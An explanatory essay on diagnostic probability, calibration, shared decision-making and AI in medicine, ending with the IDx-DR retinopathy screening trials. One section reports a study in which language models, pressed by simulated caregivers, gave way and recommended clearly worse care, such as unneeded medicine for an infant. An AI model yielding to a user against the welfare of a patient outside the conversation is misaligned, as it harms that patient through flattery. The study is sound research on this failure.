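Clearer wording can remove some apparent uncertainty. *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* found that 15.5% of the original scan reports were indeterminate. When the researchers reassessed the wording against fixed levels of certainty, without looking at the scans, the share fell to 12.0%, so imprecise language accounted for almost a quarter of the indeterminate reports. Patients were also more likely to have appendicitis when the report expressed more certainty, so the radiologists'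 judgments contained useful information.

Teaching can change radiologists' wording too. In *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, radiologists used more definite phrases after each round of teaching. The study cites research by Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% after "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% after "benign cyst". More definite wording would spare many patients a scan, but if the radiologist doesn't have good reason to be more certain, it could stop a patient with a tumour from getting the scan that would have found it.

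A scale like LELEX is least informative at the low probabilities where many treatment decisions fall. Patients A and B each have a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease, and a report using the scale's phrases would call this "less likely", the same phrase it would use for 1%. That is enough for patient B, who should decline treatment at any probability below 30%. But patient A should have treatment at 15% and not at 1%, and A's doctor couldn't tell from the report which probability applied. The usual 10% threshold for extensive surgery on an ovarian tumour is in the same category.

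### How accurate are clinicians' own numbers?

A percentage avoids these problems of wording, but it may be wrong. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues asked 553 American primary-care practitioners to estimate the probability of disease in four common situations. Most were doctors, and about half were still in training. The table shows their median estimates, followed in brackets by the ranges the researchers took from published evidence.

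| Disease and test | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Breast cancer, mammogram | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (below 0.05%) |
| Reduced blood flow to the heart, exercise test | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.43–2.5%) |
| Urinary infection, urine culture | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.11%) |

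Every estimate was too high. The practitioners did no better on a question that gave them all the numbers they needed. They had to estimate how likely someone with a positive test result was to have a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000, using a test with 100% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Of 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 of the 999 without it. The correct answer is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%, but the practitioners' median answer was 95%.

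Most of the errors in the four clinical cases began with practitioners' estimates of the probability of disease before the test. Morgan and colleagues measured how strongly each practitioner reacted to a result by calculating a likelihood ratio, the number by which a result multiplies the odds of disease. The published ratio for a positive mammogram is between 13 and 33. Applied correctly to the practitioners' starting estimate of 5%, it gives a probability between 41% and 63%, so their answer of 50% after a positive result is consistent with that estimate. But the woman in the question was 45, with no symptoms or special risk factors, and her probability of cancer before the test was about 0.25%.

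The practitioners also treated a positive exercise test as about eight times as informative as it is, and the typical respondent wrongly thought that a negative mammogram made no difference.

The survey probably overstates some of the errors. The man in the urinary question had foul-smelling urine but no pain or difficulty urinating, so bacteria in his urine wouldn't count as an infection that needs treatment. Some respondents may have been estimating the chance that he had bacteria in his urine, which a positive culture makes probable. Still, 71% said they would give him antibiotics.

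A wrong probability doesn't always lead to a wrong decision. After a negative X-ray, 72.5% of respondents would still treat the patient for pneumonia. The true probability is 10% to 19%, and treating could be reasonable if untreated pneumonia is more than about nine times as bad as needless antibiotics. The error does more damage when the estimate is given to someone else to act on. A woman told she has a 50% chance of breast cancer, when the true chance is 3% to 9%, can't make a good decision, however well she knows her own values.

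*Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports how 414 family physicians in Istanbul answered similar questions. The physicians gave the same median answer, 95%, to the question about the 1-in-1,000 disease. They put the probability of cancer before a cervical smear at 5%, compared with a published figure of 0.01%.

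One of the answers that study treats as correct looks wrong. It puts a patient's probability of COVID-19 at 45% to 56% before a PCR test and only 0.04% after a negative result. The test would have to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 infections for this to be true, and real PCR tests miss far more. The physicians' estimate of 50% after the negative result was still too high, but by less than the study suggests.

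Neither survey tested pathologists, who may be better at estimating the probabilities of diseases they see every week. Heckerman had some reason to be optimistic, since Pathfinder performed well with Nathwani's probabilities. But Nathwani was a leading specialist, and he gave those probabilities over many hours of careful questioning.

Clinicians estimate probabilities much more accurately when a test's accuracy is presented clearly. Ataç and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians got only 8% of estimates right when they received a test's sensitivity and specificity, 34% when they received a likelihood ratio, and 73% when they received a graph. A computer could also do the arithmetic, as Pathfinder did, but the result would still depend on the starting probability.

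### Do AI probabilities deserve to be used?

An AI system can report a probability for every disease on its list, but high diagnostic accuracy doesn't show that the probabilities are right. Suppose two programs assess 1,000 patients like A and B, 150 of whom have Hodgkin's disease. One program gives every patient a 15% probability of Hodgkin's and the other gives every patient 1%. Both diagnose mononucleosis every time, so both are 85% accurate. But the second program's 1% estimate would lead patient A to miss a worthwhile treatment.

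The Brier score can tell them apart. It takes the difference between each stated probability and what happened (1 for disease, 0 for no disease), squares it, and averages the results. Lower is better:

First program: 0.15 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.15)² = 0.128

Second program: 0.15 × (1 − 0.01)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.01)² = 0.147

Humpherys and Jones recommend using a score of this kind, rather than accuracy, to choose between versions of a model. They note that models can pick the right label while being much too confident about it.

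Researchers often measure calibration directly as well. Wang and colleagues describe the standard method, which groups patients by the probability they received, compares that probability with how many had the disease, and averages the gaps. Suppose a program gives 80 patients a 10% probability and 12 of them (15%) have the disease. It gives another 20 patients a 70% probability and 10 of them (50%) have it. The average error is:

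0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 percentage points

A smaller gap can do more harm than a larger one. For someone with a treatment threshold of 12%, the program's estimate of 10% leads to the wrong decision, while 70% and 50% both lead to treatment.

Poor calibration can sometimes be fixed without retraining the model. Wang and colleagues applied their correction to both radiologists and language models, and it improved the models' calibration by changing how often they used each phrase. Anyone doing this for a diagnostic system needs data from many patients with known outcomes.

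It's also easy to mistake decisiveness for calibration. *Machine Learning-Driven Probability Scoring Enhances Diagnostic Certainty and Reduces Costs* evaluates a program that estimates the probability of infection around an artificial joint. The program left 0.4% of cases undecided, while different groups of physicians left between 5.1% and 43.4%. This could be an advance, because an undecided case may mean more tests and delayed treatment. But a program that gave every patient a probability of either 1% or 99% would also leave no cases undecided, even if many of those probabilities were badly wrong.

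Some uncertainty comes from gaps in medical knowledge, and a better model can't remove it. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (İlgen, Tolias and colleagues, 2026) discusses rare genetic variants that nobody has tested in a laboratory and that databases classify inconsistently. Under the usual guidelines for classifying variants, a computer's prediction counts only as supporting evidence, and strong evidence about what a variant does requires a validated experiment. If a model reported a 93% probability that such a variant is harmful, the doctor might not realise how little evidence there was.

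Uncertainty can also disappear when software copies or summarises a record. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) is a test of whether language models preserve it. The test distinguishes five kinds of statement about a disease:

- The doctor has ruled it out.
- The doctor favours it but isn't sure.
- The doctor thinks it plausible, with less commitment.
- The doctor says that nobody can tell yet.
- The doctor mentions it only as something to check for or follow up.

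A request for an X-ray "to rule out pneumonia" belongs in the last group. If a summary shortens it to "pneumonia", the next doctor may mistake a question for a diagnosis. Clinicians also leave out uncertainty when they write notes. In *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, 74% of the 420 hospital admission notes that gave a single diagnosis had no wording about its certainty. A model that learns from such notes, or relies on them, can't recover doubts that clinicians didn't record.

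### Why a calibrated number can be wrong for one patient

Calibration is measured across a group, so a well-calibrated model can still give individual patients the wrong risk. Suppose a model gives 200 women a 20% risk that their ovarian tumour is malignant, and 40 of them do have cancer. The model is perfectly calibrated for this group. But suppose 100 of the women carry an inherited mutation that the model doesn't include, and 35 of them have cancer, compared with 5 of the other 100. The right figure is then 35% for the carriers and 5% for the others, so 20% is wrong for all 200 women. At the usual 10% threshold, the model would lead to extensive surgery for the 100 women whose risk is only 5%.

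A doctor who knows about the mutation can correct for it. It is harder to notice that a model has moved to a hospital with a different mix of patients. Humpherys and Jones use a hypothetical example from breast imaging to show how much this can matter. Radiologists sort findings into numbered categories, including category 3 ("probably benign"), with a cancer risk of no more than about 2%, and category 4A ("low suspicion"), with a risk above 2% and up to 10%. In the example, the actual risks are 1% for category 3 and 6% for category 4A.

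For one scan, the model gives a 70% probability that an expert would choose category 3 and a 30% probability of 4A. The woman's risk of cancer is:

0.70 × 1% + 0.30 × 6% = 2.5%

This is already above the 2% limit for category 3, although category 3 is the model's most likely label.

Now suppose that the developers trained the model where 90% of these scans were category 3 and 10% were 4A, and a clinic uses it where the split is 60% to 40%. A scan that looks the same is more likely to be 4A at the clinic, because 4A is more common there. The corrected risk takes four steps:

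1. At the original site, the odds of 4A before anyone looked at the scan were 10 to 90, or 0.11.
2. The model's 30% is the same as odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. The scan therefore multiplied the odds by about 3.9.
3. At the clinic, the odds start at 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 3.9 gives about 2.6, which is a 72% probability of 4A.
4. The risk of cancer is 0.28 × 1% + 0.72 × 6% = 4.6%.

Although the scan and the software are the same, the woman's risk is almost twice what the model's output implied, and the most likely category has changed from 3 to 4A.

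The correction assumes that scans in each category look alike at both sites and carry the same risk of cancer. It also requires knowing the mix of patients at both sites, so developers would need to publish theirs. The clinic could check the result by following its own patients, though this takes time when most of them don't have cancer.

Doctors also need to know whether the model's number already accounts for how common the disease is. Humpherys and Jones point out that doctors combine a test result with what they believed before the test, but may let a specialist's considered opinion replace their own. An AI output could be like either a test result or a specialist's opinion, and the screen rarely makes clear which. At the clinic, a doctor who knows that 4A is common would be right to raise the model's 30%. If the software had already made that correction and reported 72%, raising it again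 would count 4A's prevalence twice.

### Does admitting uncertainty lower trust?

Doctors seem reluctant to tell patients how unsure they are. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, doctors responding to imagined cases rarely said outright that their working diagnosis might be wrong, and were more likely to hint at it. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* describes 78 real consultations at memory clinics, where test results are often ambiguous. The doctor expressed no uncertainty in 27% of these consultations.

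Patients may trust a doctor less for stating uncertainty too bluntly. *Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care*, a review of 19 studies, includes a 2018 experiment by Viraj Bhise and colleagues in which parents read about a doctor who was unsure what was wrong with a child. They trusted the doctor less when the doctor openly admitted not knowing than when the doctor gave a most likely diagnosis or listed several possibilities. However, Jaber and colleagues cite evidence that acknowledging uncertainty strengthens the relationship between doctor and patient.

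These findings may be compatible. A doctor who lists possible diseases also admits uncertainty, but shows that they have thought about the problem and know what to look for. Giving a probability for each disease might have the same advantage over saying "I don't know". The experiment used imaginary visits, and real patients may care more about honesty once they learn that a confident diagnosis was wrong.

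The wording of a probability also matters, as McNeil and colleagues found when they presented outcomes as chances of living or chances of dying. Stating both possibilities, such as "15 of 100 people with these results have Hodgkin's disease and 85 don't", at least avoids emphasising only one.

### Do clinicians want a number or a recommendation?

In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19 doctors who treat badly injured children about a system that would help them decide on blood transfusions. Seventeen wanted the system to recommend a treatment, and 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need a transfusion, so most wanted both. Some of the nine physicians they then interviewed found a risk level hard to use by itself. One said a "medium risk" label would only raise the question "is it recommended, or is it not?"

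The researchers then tested 35 clinicians on 12 simulated cases. The clinicians listened to a spoken report lasting about a minute and a half, and had another 30 seconds to decide whether the child needed blood or brain surgery. Each clinician saw three kinds of case:

- Three cases had no AI support.
- Three had a screen that organised the patient's information as it came in.
- Six had the same screen, followed at the end of the report by a risk prediction and a recommendation for each treatment. A quarter of the recommendations were deliberately wrong.

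The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the recommendations as with no AI. The information alone did not significantly improve them. This is weaker evidence for recommendations than it appears, because the difference between recommendations and information alone was not significant, and the timing of the answers makes the result harder to interpret.

Many clinicians settled on an answer before the report ended, when the two screens were still identical. Those early answers were right 64% of the time in cases that would later show a recommendation and 55% of the time in cases that wouldn't, a difference the recommendation can't have caused. Among answers given after the report, the figures were closer, at 68% and 65%. In the 203 decisions where a correct recommendation appeared in time, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times.

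The experiment also had no cases with a risk prediction but no recommendation, so it didn't test whether a number alone would have been less useful. The interviews are better evidence on that point. A probability is little help without a treatment threshold, and a doctor with 30 seconds to decide has no time to work one out.

However, a recommendation has someone's threshold built into it. Twelve of the clinicians ignored the recommendations, and one surgeon objected that "Many of these decisions are based on values and not data." This matters much more for patients A and B than for a child who is bleeding to death, because almost every family would want the transfusion for that child.

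A report could guide patients without choosing for them. At a 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease, treatment is the better choice for anyone who thinks leaving the cancer untreated would be more than 5.7 times as bad as having the treatment needlessly (0.85 / 0.15 = 5.7). Patient A puts this ratio at 14 and patient B puts it at 2.3, so treatment is the better choice for A but not for B.

The probability wouldn't have to be exact, because A should still have treatment and B should still decline it if the true figure were anywhere from 7% to 29%. Estimates from a pathologist or program that were usually within a factor of two would therefore nearly always be good enough for these two patients. Estimates like those in the American survey would not be good enough, because the practitioners put a 45-year-old woman's risk of breast cancer at about 20 times its true value.

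## Can clinicians and patients share a decision model?

A doctor who receives a well-calibrated 15% probability of Hodgkin's disease still has to find out how much treatment would help and how much this patient would mind being treated without having the disease. No one person knows all of this. Heckerman hoped that everyone involved, including the patient, would eventually put what they know into one decision model that explicitly represents the options, probabilities and utilities.

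### What each person would supply

For patient A, the model might contain:

| Part of the model | Who supplies it | Patient A |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Treating doctor | Treat now, or wait for clearer signs |
| Probability of Hodgkin's disease | Pathologist | 15% |
| Chance of cure if it is Hodgkin's | Oncologist | 90% if treated now, 20% if treated later |
| Harm of needless treatment | Patient | 0.05 |

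If a cure counts as 1 and death as 0, the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, which gives A a threshold of 6.7%.

Suppose a new drug raises the chance of cure after waiting to 60%. The benefit of treating now falls to 0.30, and A's threshold rises to 14.3%. A should still have treatment, but only just, so another look at the slide could now change the decision. In a shared model, the pathologist would see this as soon as the oncologist changed the figure, whereas with separate reports the pathologist would probably consider the case closed.

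A shared model wouldn't stop one person from making the choice for everyone else. A treating doctor who omits waiting from the list of options has ruled it out before anyone asks the patient. But the other people using the model could see that the option was missing.

Pathfinder's model was an influence diagram, a drawing in which each uncertain fact, decision and utility appears once and arrows show what depends on what. *The Influence of Influence Diagrams in Medicine* reports that these diagrams spread "surprisingly slowly" in medicine and that clinicians seem to prefer decision trees, which have a separate branch for every possible sequence of events. A small tree is easy to follow, but ten yes/no facts produce 1,024 branches, so trees don't suit a model that several specialists are meant to extend.

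### Two ways to measure a utility

The patient's part of the model is the hardest to fill in. Researchers usually measure utilities with either the standard gamble, which is the method behind Nathwani's magic pill, or the time trade-off.

In the standard gamble, a man with angina (chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart) imagines a treatment that will either cure him or kill him at once. He would take it if the chance of a cure were 97% and refuse it at 93%. At 95% he can't decide, so his utility for living with angina is 0.95.

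In the time trade-off, the patient chooses between ten years with angina and a shorter life without it. He values eight years without angina as much as ten with it, so his utility for life with angina is 8 / 10 = 0.80.

If he followed decision theory and valued every year of life equally, the two answers would be the same. In practice, the gamble usually gives a higher number because many people are very reluctant to risk immediate death. The difference can change the recommendation. An operation that kills 10% of patients and cures the rest has an expected utility of 0.90, which is worse than living with angina by his first answer but better by his second. If the operation killed only 3%, its expected utility would be 0.97, and he should have it by either answer.

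People's stated preferences also change with the wording of the question, as McNeil and colleagues found, and with their health. People who live with an illness or disability usually give it a higher utility than healthy people who imagine having it. A patient who expects to be miserable after an operation may therefore be wrong about how he will feel a year later, and it isn't obvious whether the model should use his opinion from before the operation or after it.

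*Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (2013) notes that most people find these gambles difficult when the probabilities are small, as they are for minor harms. Hardly anyone can feel the difference between a five-in-a-million and a fifty-in-a-million chance of death. Patients could instead put a price on the harm, as Nathwani did, but they may find that distasteful, and their answer depends on how rich they are.

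### An early model for the consulting room

*A Representation of Uncertainty to Aid Insight into Decision Models* (Jimison, 2013) describes a program that came close to Heckerman's idea. Jimison designed the program, the Angina Communication Tool, in the late 1980s for a cardiologist and patient to use together, for example when choosing between drugs and bypass surgery.

The program started with a model of the typical patient. Each probability and utility was a range instead of a single number, and the patient's answers narrowed the ranges. For instance, a sedentary patient tends to mind occasional angina less than an active one. The program ranked its questions by comparing their value of information with the time and effort they required. Asking the patient's age took almost none, asking how many blocks the patient walked each day took a little, and a standard gamble took a lot. When no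 question was worth the time and effort, the program suggested stopping.

Pathfinder used the same calculation to choose features. Here it chooses questions about the patient's life and values, so most patients would need to answer only a few. The screen also showed each option's expected utility with error bars and hid any fact that couldn't change the choice.

The starting ranges were the program's weak point because researchers had measured utilities in very few groups of patients, and an expert had to guess most of them. A sedentary man who longs to go hill-walking again would get the wrong utility unless the program asked him about it. Jimison reports no test of the program with patients.

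### Aids that inform

Most decision aids that hospitals use today do not calculate anything. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* describes them as pamphlets, videos or web resources that set out the options, with their benefits and harms, and help people think about what matters most to them. They support shared decision-making, in which clinician and patient choose together, but the patient has to weigh the benefits and harms.

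The evidence that they help is good. Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the latest review from Cochrane, combined 209 randomised trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

- Knowledge rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale.
- People were 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks.
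- They were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.
- The share who left the decision to the clinician fell by 28%.
- Regret about the decision didn't change.

If 40 of every 100 patients given usual care would make an informed choice that matched their values, about 70 would do so with a decision aid. The reviewers have only moderate confidence in this result because it comes from 21 of the trials.

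The reviewers also planned to look at health outcomes connected to patients' preferences, but their main findings include no result for these. Ordinary measures of health could be misleading here anyway, because a decision aid can succeed even when survival gets worse. If an aid helps people with laryngeal cancer realise that they would rather keep their voice, more of them will choose the treatment with worse survival.

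Results for one kind of decision can be much weaker than results across all decisions. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice* pooled 19 trials and found slightly less uncertainty among the men who used an aid, but no significant effect on whether they discussed screening with a doctor or chose to be screened. The aids usually left out how accurate the screening tests were. Without that information, neither a man nor his doctor can work out what a positive result would mean.

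### Aids that calculate a recommendation

A few researchers have combined each patient's own utilities with the probabilities to recommend an option. This is much closer to what Heckerman had in mind, but the results are less encouraging.

One trial concerned atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. Anticoagulant drugs prevent many of these strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* that guidelines don't definitively recommend for or against the drugs when the risk of stroke is borderline. An ordinary aid for this decision, like the one in *Assessment of Shared Decision-making for Stroke Prevention in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation*, shows patients their own risks and compares the treatments on issues they care about.

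*Medical communication and technology* describes a trial that compared two computer programs with paper guidelines. One program showed patients their risks and benefits and helped them discuss the choice with a doctor. The other also took them through standard gambles, put their utilities into a model of how their health might change over time, and showed them the result. The trial dropped this second program after researchers who watched the sessions and interviewed participants found that the gamble confused people and was unlikely to give valid answers about their values.

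The DiAMOND trial avoided the gamble. It recruited 742 pregnant women in England and Scotland who had previously had one caesarean and now had to choose between a planned vaginal birth and another caesarean. Montgomery (2004), in *The DiAMOND trial protocol*, explains what the women in each group received in addition to usual care:

- One group got an information program, which described the possible outcomes for mother and baby and gave their probabilities.
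- Another group got a decision analysis. These women read about the same outcomes without the probabilities and rated each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The program then combined their ratings with the probabilities in a hidden decision tree and printed out a "preferred option".
- The third group got nothing extra.

The main measure was decisional conflict, a score out of 100 for how unsure people feel about a choice. Montgomery, Emmett and colleagues (2007) report in *Two decision aids for mode of delivery among women with previous caesarean* that scores were 6.2 points lower with the information program than with usual care, and 4.0 points lower with the decision analysis. The protocol treated differences of about 5 to 7.5 points as important, so only the information program clearly reached that level. The difference between the two programs could be due to chance, but there is no sign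 that calculating a recommendation made women feel surer than information alone did.

The recommendation may have changed what some women did. In the decision-analysis group, 37% of women gave birth vaginally, compared with 30% in the usual-care group and, according to HEXI's *Making decisions about birth after caesarean*, 29% in the information group. After adjustment, the difference from usual care could still have been due to chance. A higher rate also isn't evidence of better decisions, since the program could have revealed what women wanted or steered some of them away from it.

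The second possibility is worrying because a rating on a line, though easy to give, isn't the same as a utility. If the bottom of the scale is the baby's death, a woman who rates a wound infection at 0.8 is in effect telling the program she would accept a 20% risk of that death to avoid the infection. No mother means that; she probably means that the infection would be unpleasant but not terrible. A program that multiplies her rating by a probability will therefore give the infection far too much weight.

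This also wasn't a shared model in Heckerman's sense. The women couldn't see the tree or the probabilities, and a researcher usually ran the session in the woman's home or workplace without her midwife or obstetrician. DiAMOND shows that patients can complete a decision analysis, but it doesn't show what would happen if patient and clinician could both examine and correct the model.

### Asking about values in conversation

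AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a diagnostic team of a patient, a clinician and an AI system, which might fill gaps that any two of them would leave. It points out that clinicians will increasingly meet patients who have consulted an AI application of their own. Under Heckerman's proposal, the AI would do the team's arithmetic and perhaps also help the patient supply the utilities.

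A language model could do this in ordinary conversation, without lotteries or sliding scales. Researchers have mostly tried it in advance care planning, where people record what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier systems that helped people explore their values and notice conflicts between them. It goes further by testing an AI proxy that would speak for the patient.

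Fifteen people aged 40 or over trained the proxy, called ACPAgent, by telling it their preferences. They then said whether they would want resuscitation in each of five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with a family in disagreement. ACPAgent's answers matched theirs 86.7% of the time. Sim and colleagues cite evidence that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

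This doesn't show that the program is a better proxy than a husband or daughter, because no relative attempted the same scenarios and ACPAgent had heard each person's preferences during the same workshop. Most people may also have given similar answers to the easier scenarios, so a simple rule could have scored well too. Still, six of the fifteen participants couldn't name anyone they would trust as a proxy, and for them the realistic alternative might be a stranger. Participants disagreed about the role such a program should have: some saw it as a way to prompt reflection, some as a legal advocate for their wishes, and others as a proxy whose decisions a human would have to approve.

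McElfresh, Dooley and colleagues (2020) imagined two uses for the same predictive model in *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* In the first, called CareDecider, a woman arrives at hospital in a coma with almost no chance of cognitive recovery. She had once reported in the program that she was strongly religious, and 97% of strongly religious users want life-sustaining treatment whatever the circumstances. The program gives her doctor an estimated 94% probability that she would want it. Even if that figure is perfectly calibrated, 6 of every 100 such patients would get treatment they would have refused, and none of them could object.

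In the second, PrefList, the model only chooses questions. A man whose lung cancer is in remission says how his wishes would change if he had a year to live, and then a month. His doctors see his answers but no prediction. PrefList differs from CareDecider roughly as Pathfinder under Heckerman's ban differed from Pathfinder without it, and it has the same limitation, because choosing questions isn't neutral either. If the model learned mostly from older white men, it might choose the wrong questions for other people. But unlike the woman in the coma, who can't correct a prediction, a patient using PrefList can correct a badly chosen question by saying something else.

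### When the AI gives way to the wrong person

A system that takes users' preferences into account can also defer to them too much. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested this with 450 cases in which someone asks for advice about an elderly parent, a child or an animal. For each case, they took the right course of action from professional guidance and found a clearly worse alternative. A simulated caregiver then either asked neutral questions or kept asking for the worse option, for up to five turns.

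The models usually began with good advice. When its first neutral answer was appropriate, GPT-5.6 Sol later gave inappropriate advice in 3.9% of cases if the caregiver stayed neutral and 33.9% if the caregiver wanted the worse option. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 19.3% and 70.2%. In one conversation, Claude Sonnet 5 offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, despite its remaining clinical objections.

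Another language model scored the answers, and it may have exaggerated the effect. In a sample that two medical trainees also reviewed, the caregiver's preference raised the failure rate by 46.7 percentage points according to the model's scores, but by 20.0 and 16.7 points according to the trainees'. The cases are also artificial, and real caregivers may give up sooner. But even an effect a third as large would be serious for advice about someone who isn't in the conversation.

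In a set of eldercare cases, a request for the worse option raised the models' failure rate by about the same amount whether it came from the patient (35.4 percentage points) or an adult child (33.4). When the models deferred to a caregiver, their responses included a question about the patient's preferences, or a suggestion to check them, only 12.6% of the time. An instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat in the child cases. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's failure rate from 56.7% to 42.1% when caregivers combined a preference for the worse option with a particular style of persuasion.

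An explicit decision model would make this kind of failure easier to catch. If an old man says that he hates hospitals, the program should lower his utility for a night in one, but not its estimate of his risk of dying at home. His doctor can't easily tell from an ordinary chat which it has done, but could see in a decision model which number had changed. If his daughter says that she hates hospitals, neither number should change unless she is also reporting his view.

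### Time, numeracy and patients who would rather not decide

The oldest objection to sharing a decision model is that there isn't enough time. Ordinary decision aids add little. Stacey and colleagues found that using one during a consultation added about a minute and a half, and that giving it to the patient beforehand made no significant difference to the consultation's length. Measuring utilities takes longer. *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation*, a study protocol, allows about 15 minutes for measuring preferences and utilities and 45 minutes for the whole patient interview. Many family doctors couldn't spare that long, so patients would have to answer most of the questions before the appointment or through software.

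Numeracy is less of an obstacle than it seems, because patients can share a model without doing the calculations. They need to understand what the outcomes would be like and roughly how likely they are, and the trials show that many more patients understand both with a decision aid. Hiding the probabilities, as DiAMOND's decision analysis did, makes the task easier but prevents patients from checking whether the recommendation makes sense.

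The objection that many patients have no settled preferences to measure is harder to answer. *Decision making about mode of delivery among pregnant women* (2007) found that women who had had a caesarean usually had no firm ideas about the next birth. A program that requires a utility will still get one from such patients and calculate with it to several decimal places. As with test recommendations, a better program would repeat the calculation across the range of answers the patient might give. It would recommend the operation to the man with angina at a 3% death rate, but at 10% it would report that his answers conflict, which would give him and his cardiologist something specific to discuss.

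Some patients don't want to decide at all. The same study found that women looked to medical staff for guidance and that some were unhappy to be responsible for the choice. In Healthtalk's *Roles of health professionals in decision-making*, one woman says she would have liked her doctor and midwife to tell her what to choose. Others on the same site felt professionals had pushed them towards a vaginal birth or a caesarean, and were glad to have information that seemed balanced. Stacey and colleagues count it as a benefit when more patients take an active part, but that would not have pleased the woman who wanted to be told what to choose.

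But a patient can supply the values without making the choice. A woman who wants her midwife to choose can still say that she dreads another emergency operation more than a long labour, and the midwife can't give her good advice without knowing that.

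## When can a system reasonably decide without a clinician?

Some AI systems are already autonomous, meaning that people act on their output without a clinician reviewing that case first. The best-studied one looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness.

### How the retinopathy system works

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, runs in ordinary primary care clinics. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. One algorithm checks whether the pictures are good enough, and if they aren't, the operator retakes them or dilates the pupils with drops. A second algorithm looks for bleeding, fatty deposits and tiny bulges in the blood vessels, then combines its findings into one result. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), that result is either "More than mild diabetic retinopathy detected: refer to an eye care professional" or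 an instruction to rescreen in 12 months. If the operator can't get good enough photographs, the system reports that instead.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 primary care sites. Existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. For comparison, expert photographers took wider, stereoscopic images, and a specialist centre graded them. These are the results for the 819 people with both a grade and an AI result:

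| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
|---|---|---|
| System recommends referral | 173 | 65 |
| System recommends rescreening in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. Another 40 people had no grade from the specialist centre, but even if the system had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would still have been 80.7%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in 2018, making it the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

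The system couldn't get good enough photographs for 33 people, and 10 of those people had retinopathy that called for referral. A clinic that treated "no result" as normal would therefore make a serious mistake.

### Why it partly escapes Heckerman's objection

Of the 238 people with a positive result, 65 (27%) did not have the disease. The system therefore diagnoses under uncertainty, and "detected" is a strong word for a 73% probability. But a positive result leads only to an appointment, and Abràmoff and colleagues point out that an eye specialist will examine the patient before treatment starts. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* also describes the system as a way to find people who need a specialist, rather than a source of final diagnoses.

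Only patients with unusual values would need a different recommendation. In the trial, the probability of disease was 73% after a positive result and 4.3% after a negative one. The system's advice is therefore right for anyone who thinks a missed case is between 0.4 and 22 times as bad as a needless appointment, because they would want to see a specialist at 73% but not at 4.3%.

Hardly anyone would be below 0.4, but some people might be above the upper limit of 22. A person terrified of blindness might well say that missing the disease is 100 times as bad as losing an afternoon, and should see a specialist even after a negative result. However, the system found 37 of the 38 cases that looked sight-threatening in the reference photographs, so most of the cases it missed were milder. For these patients, a miss usually means that moderate disease is found a year later, and far fewer people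 would consider that 22 times as bad as a needless appointment.

The system has so few possible outputs partly because it looks for only one disease. Six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration got negative results. A patient who thinks a negative result means healthy eyes, and so skips an ordinary eye exam, could be worse off for having had the test.

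### Do more patients get care?

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to either an AI exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist, with an explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, all 81 people in the AI group had completed an eye exam, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group. The AI group's completion rate was almost guaranteed because these patients were already in the clinic, but that convenience is also the system's main advantage.

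The system flagged 25 people, and only 16 of them saw a specialist within six months. A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs estimated the system's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. Retinopathy is less common in people this young, and the FDA has not cleared the system for anyone under 22.

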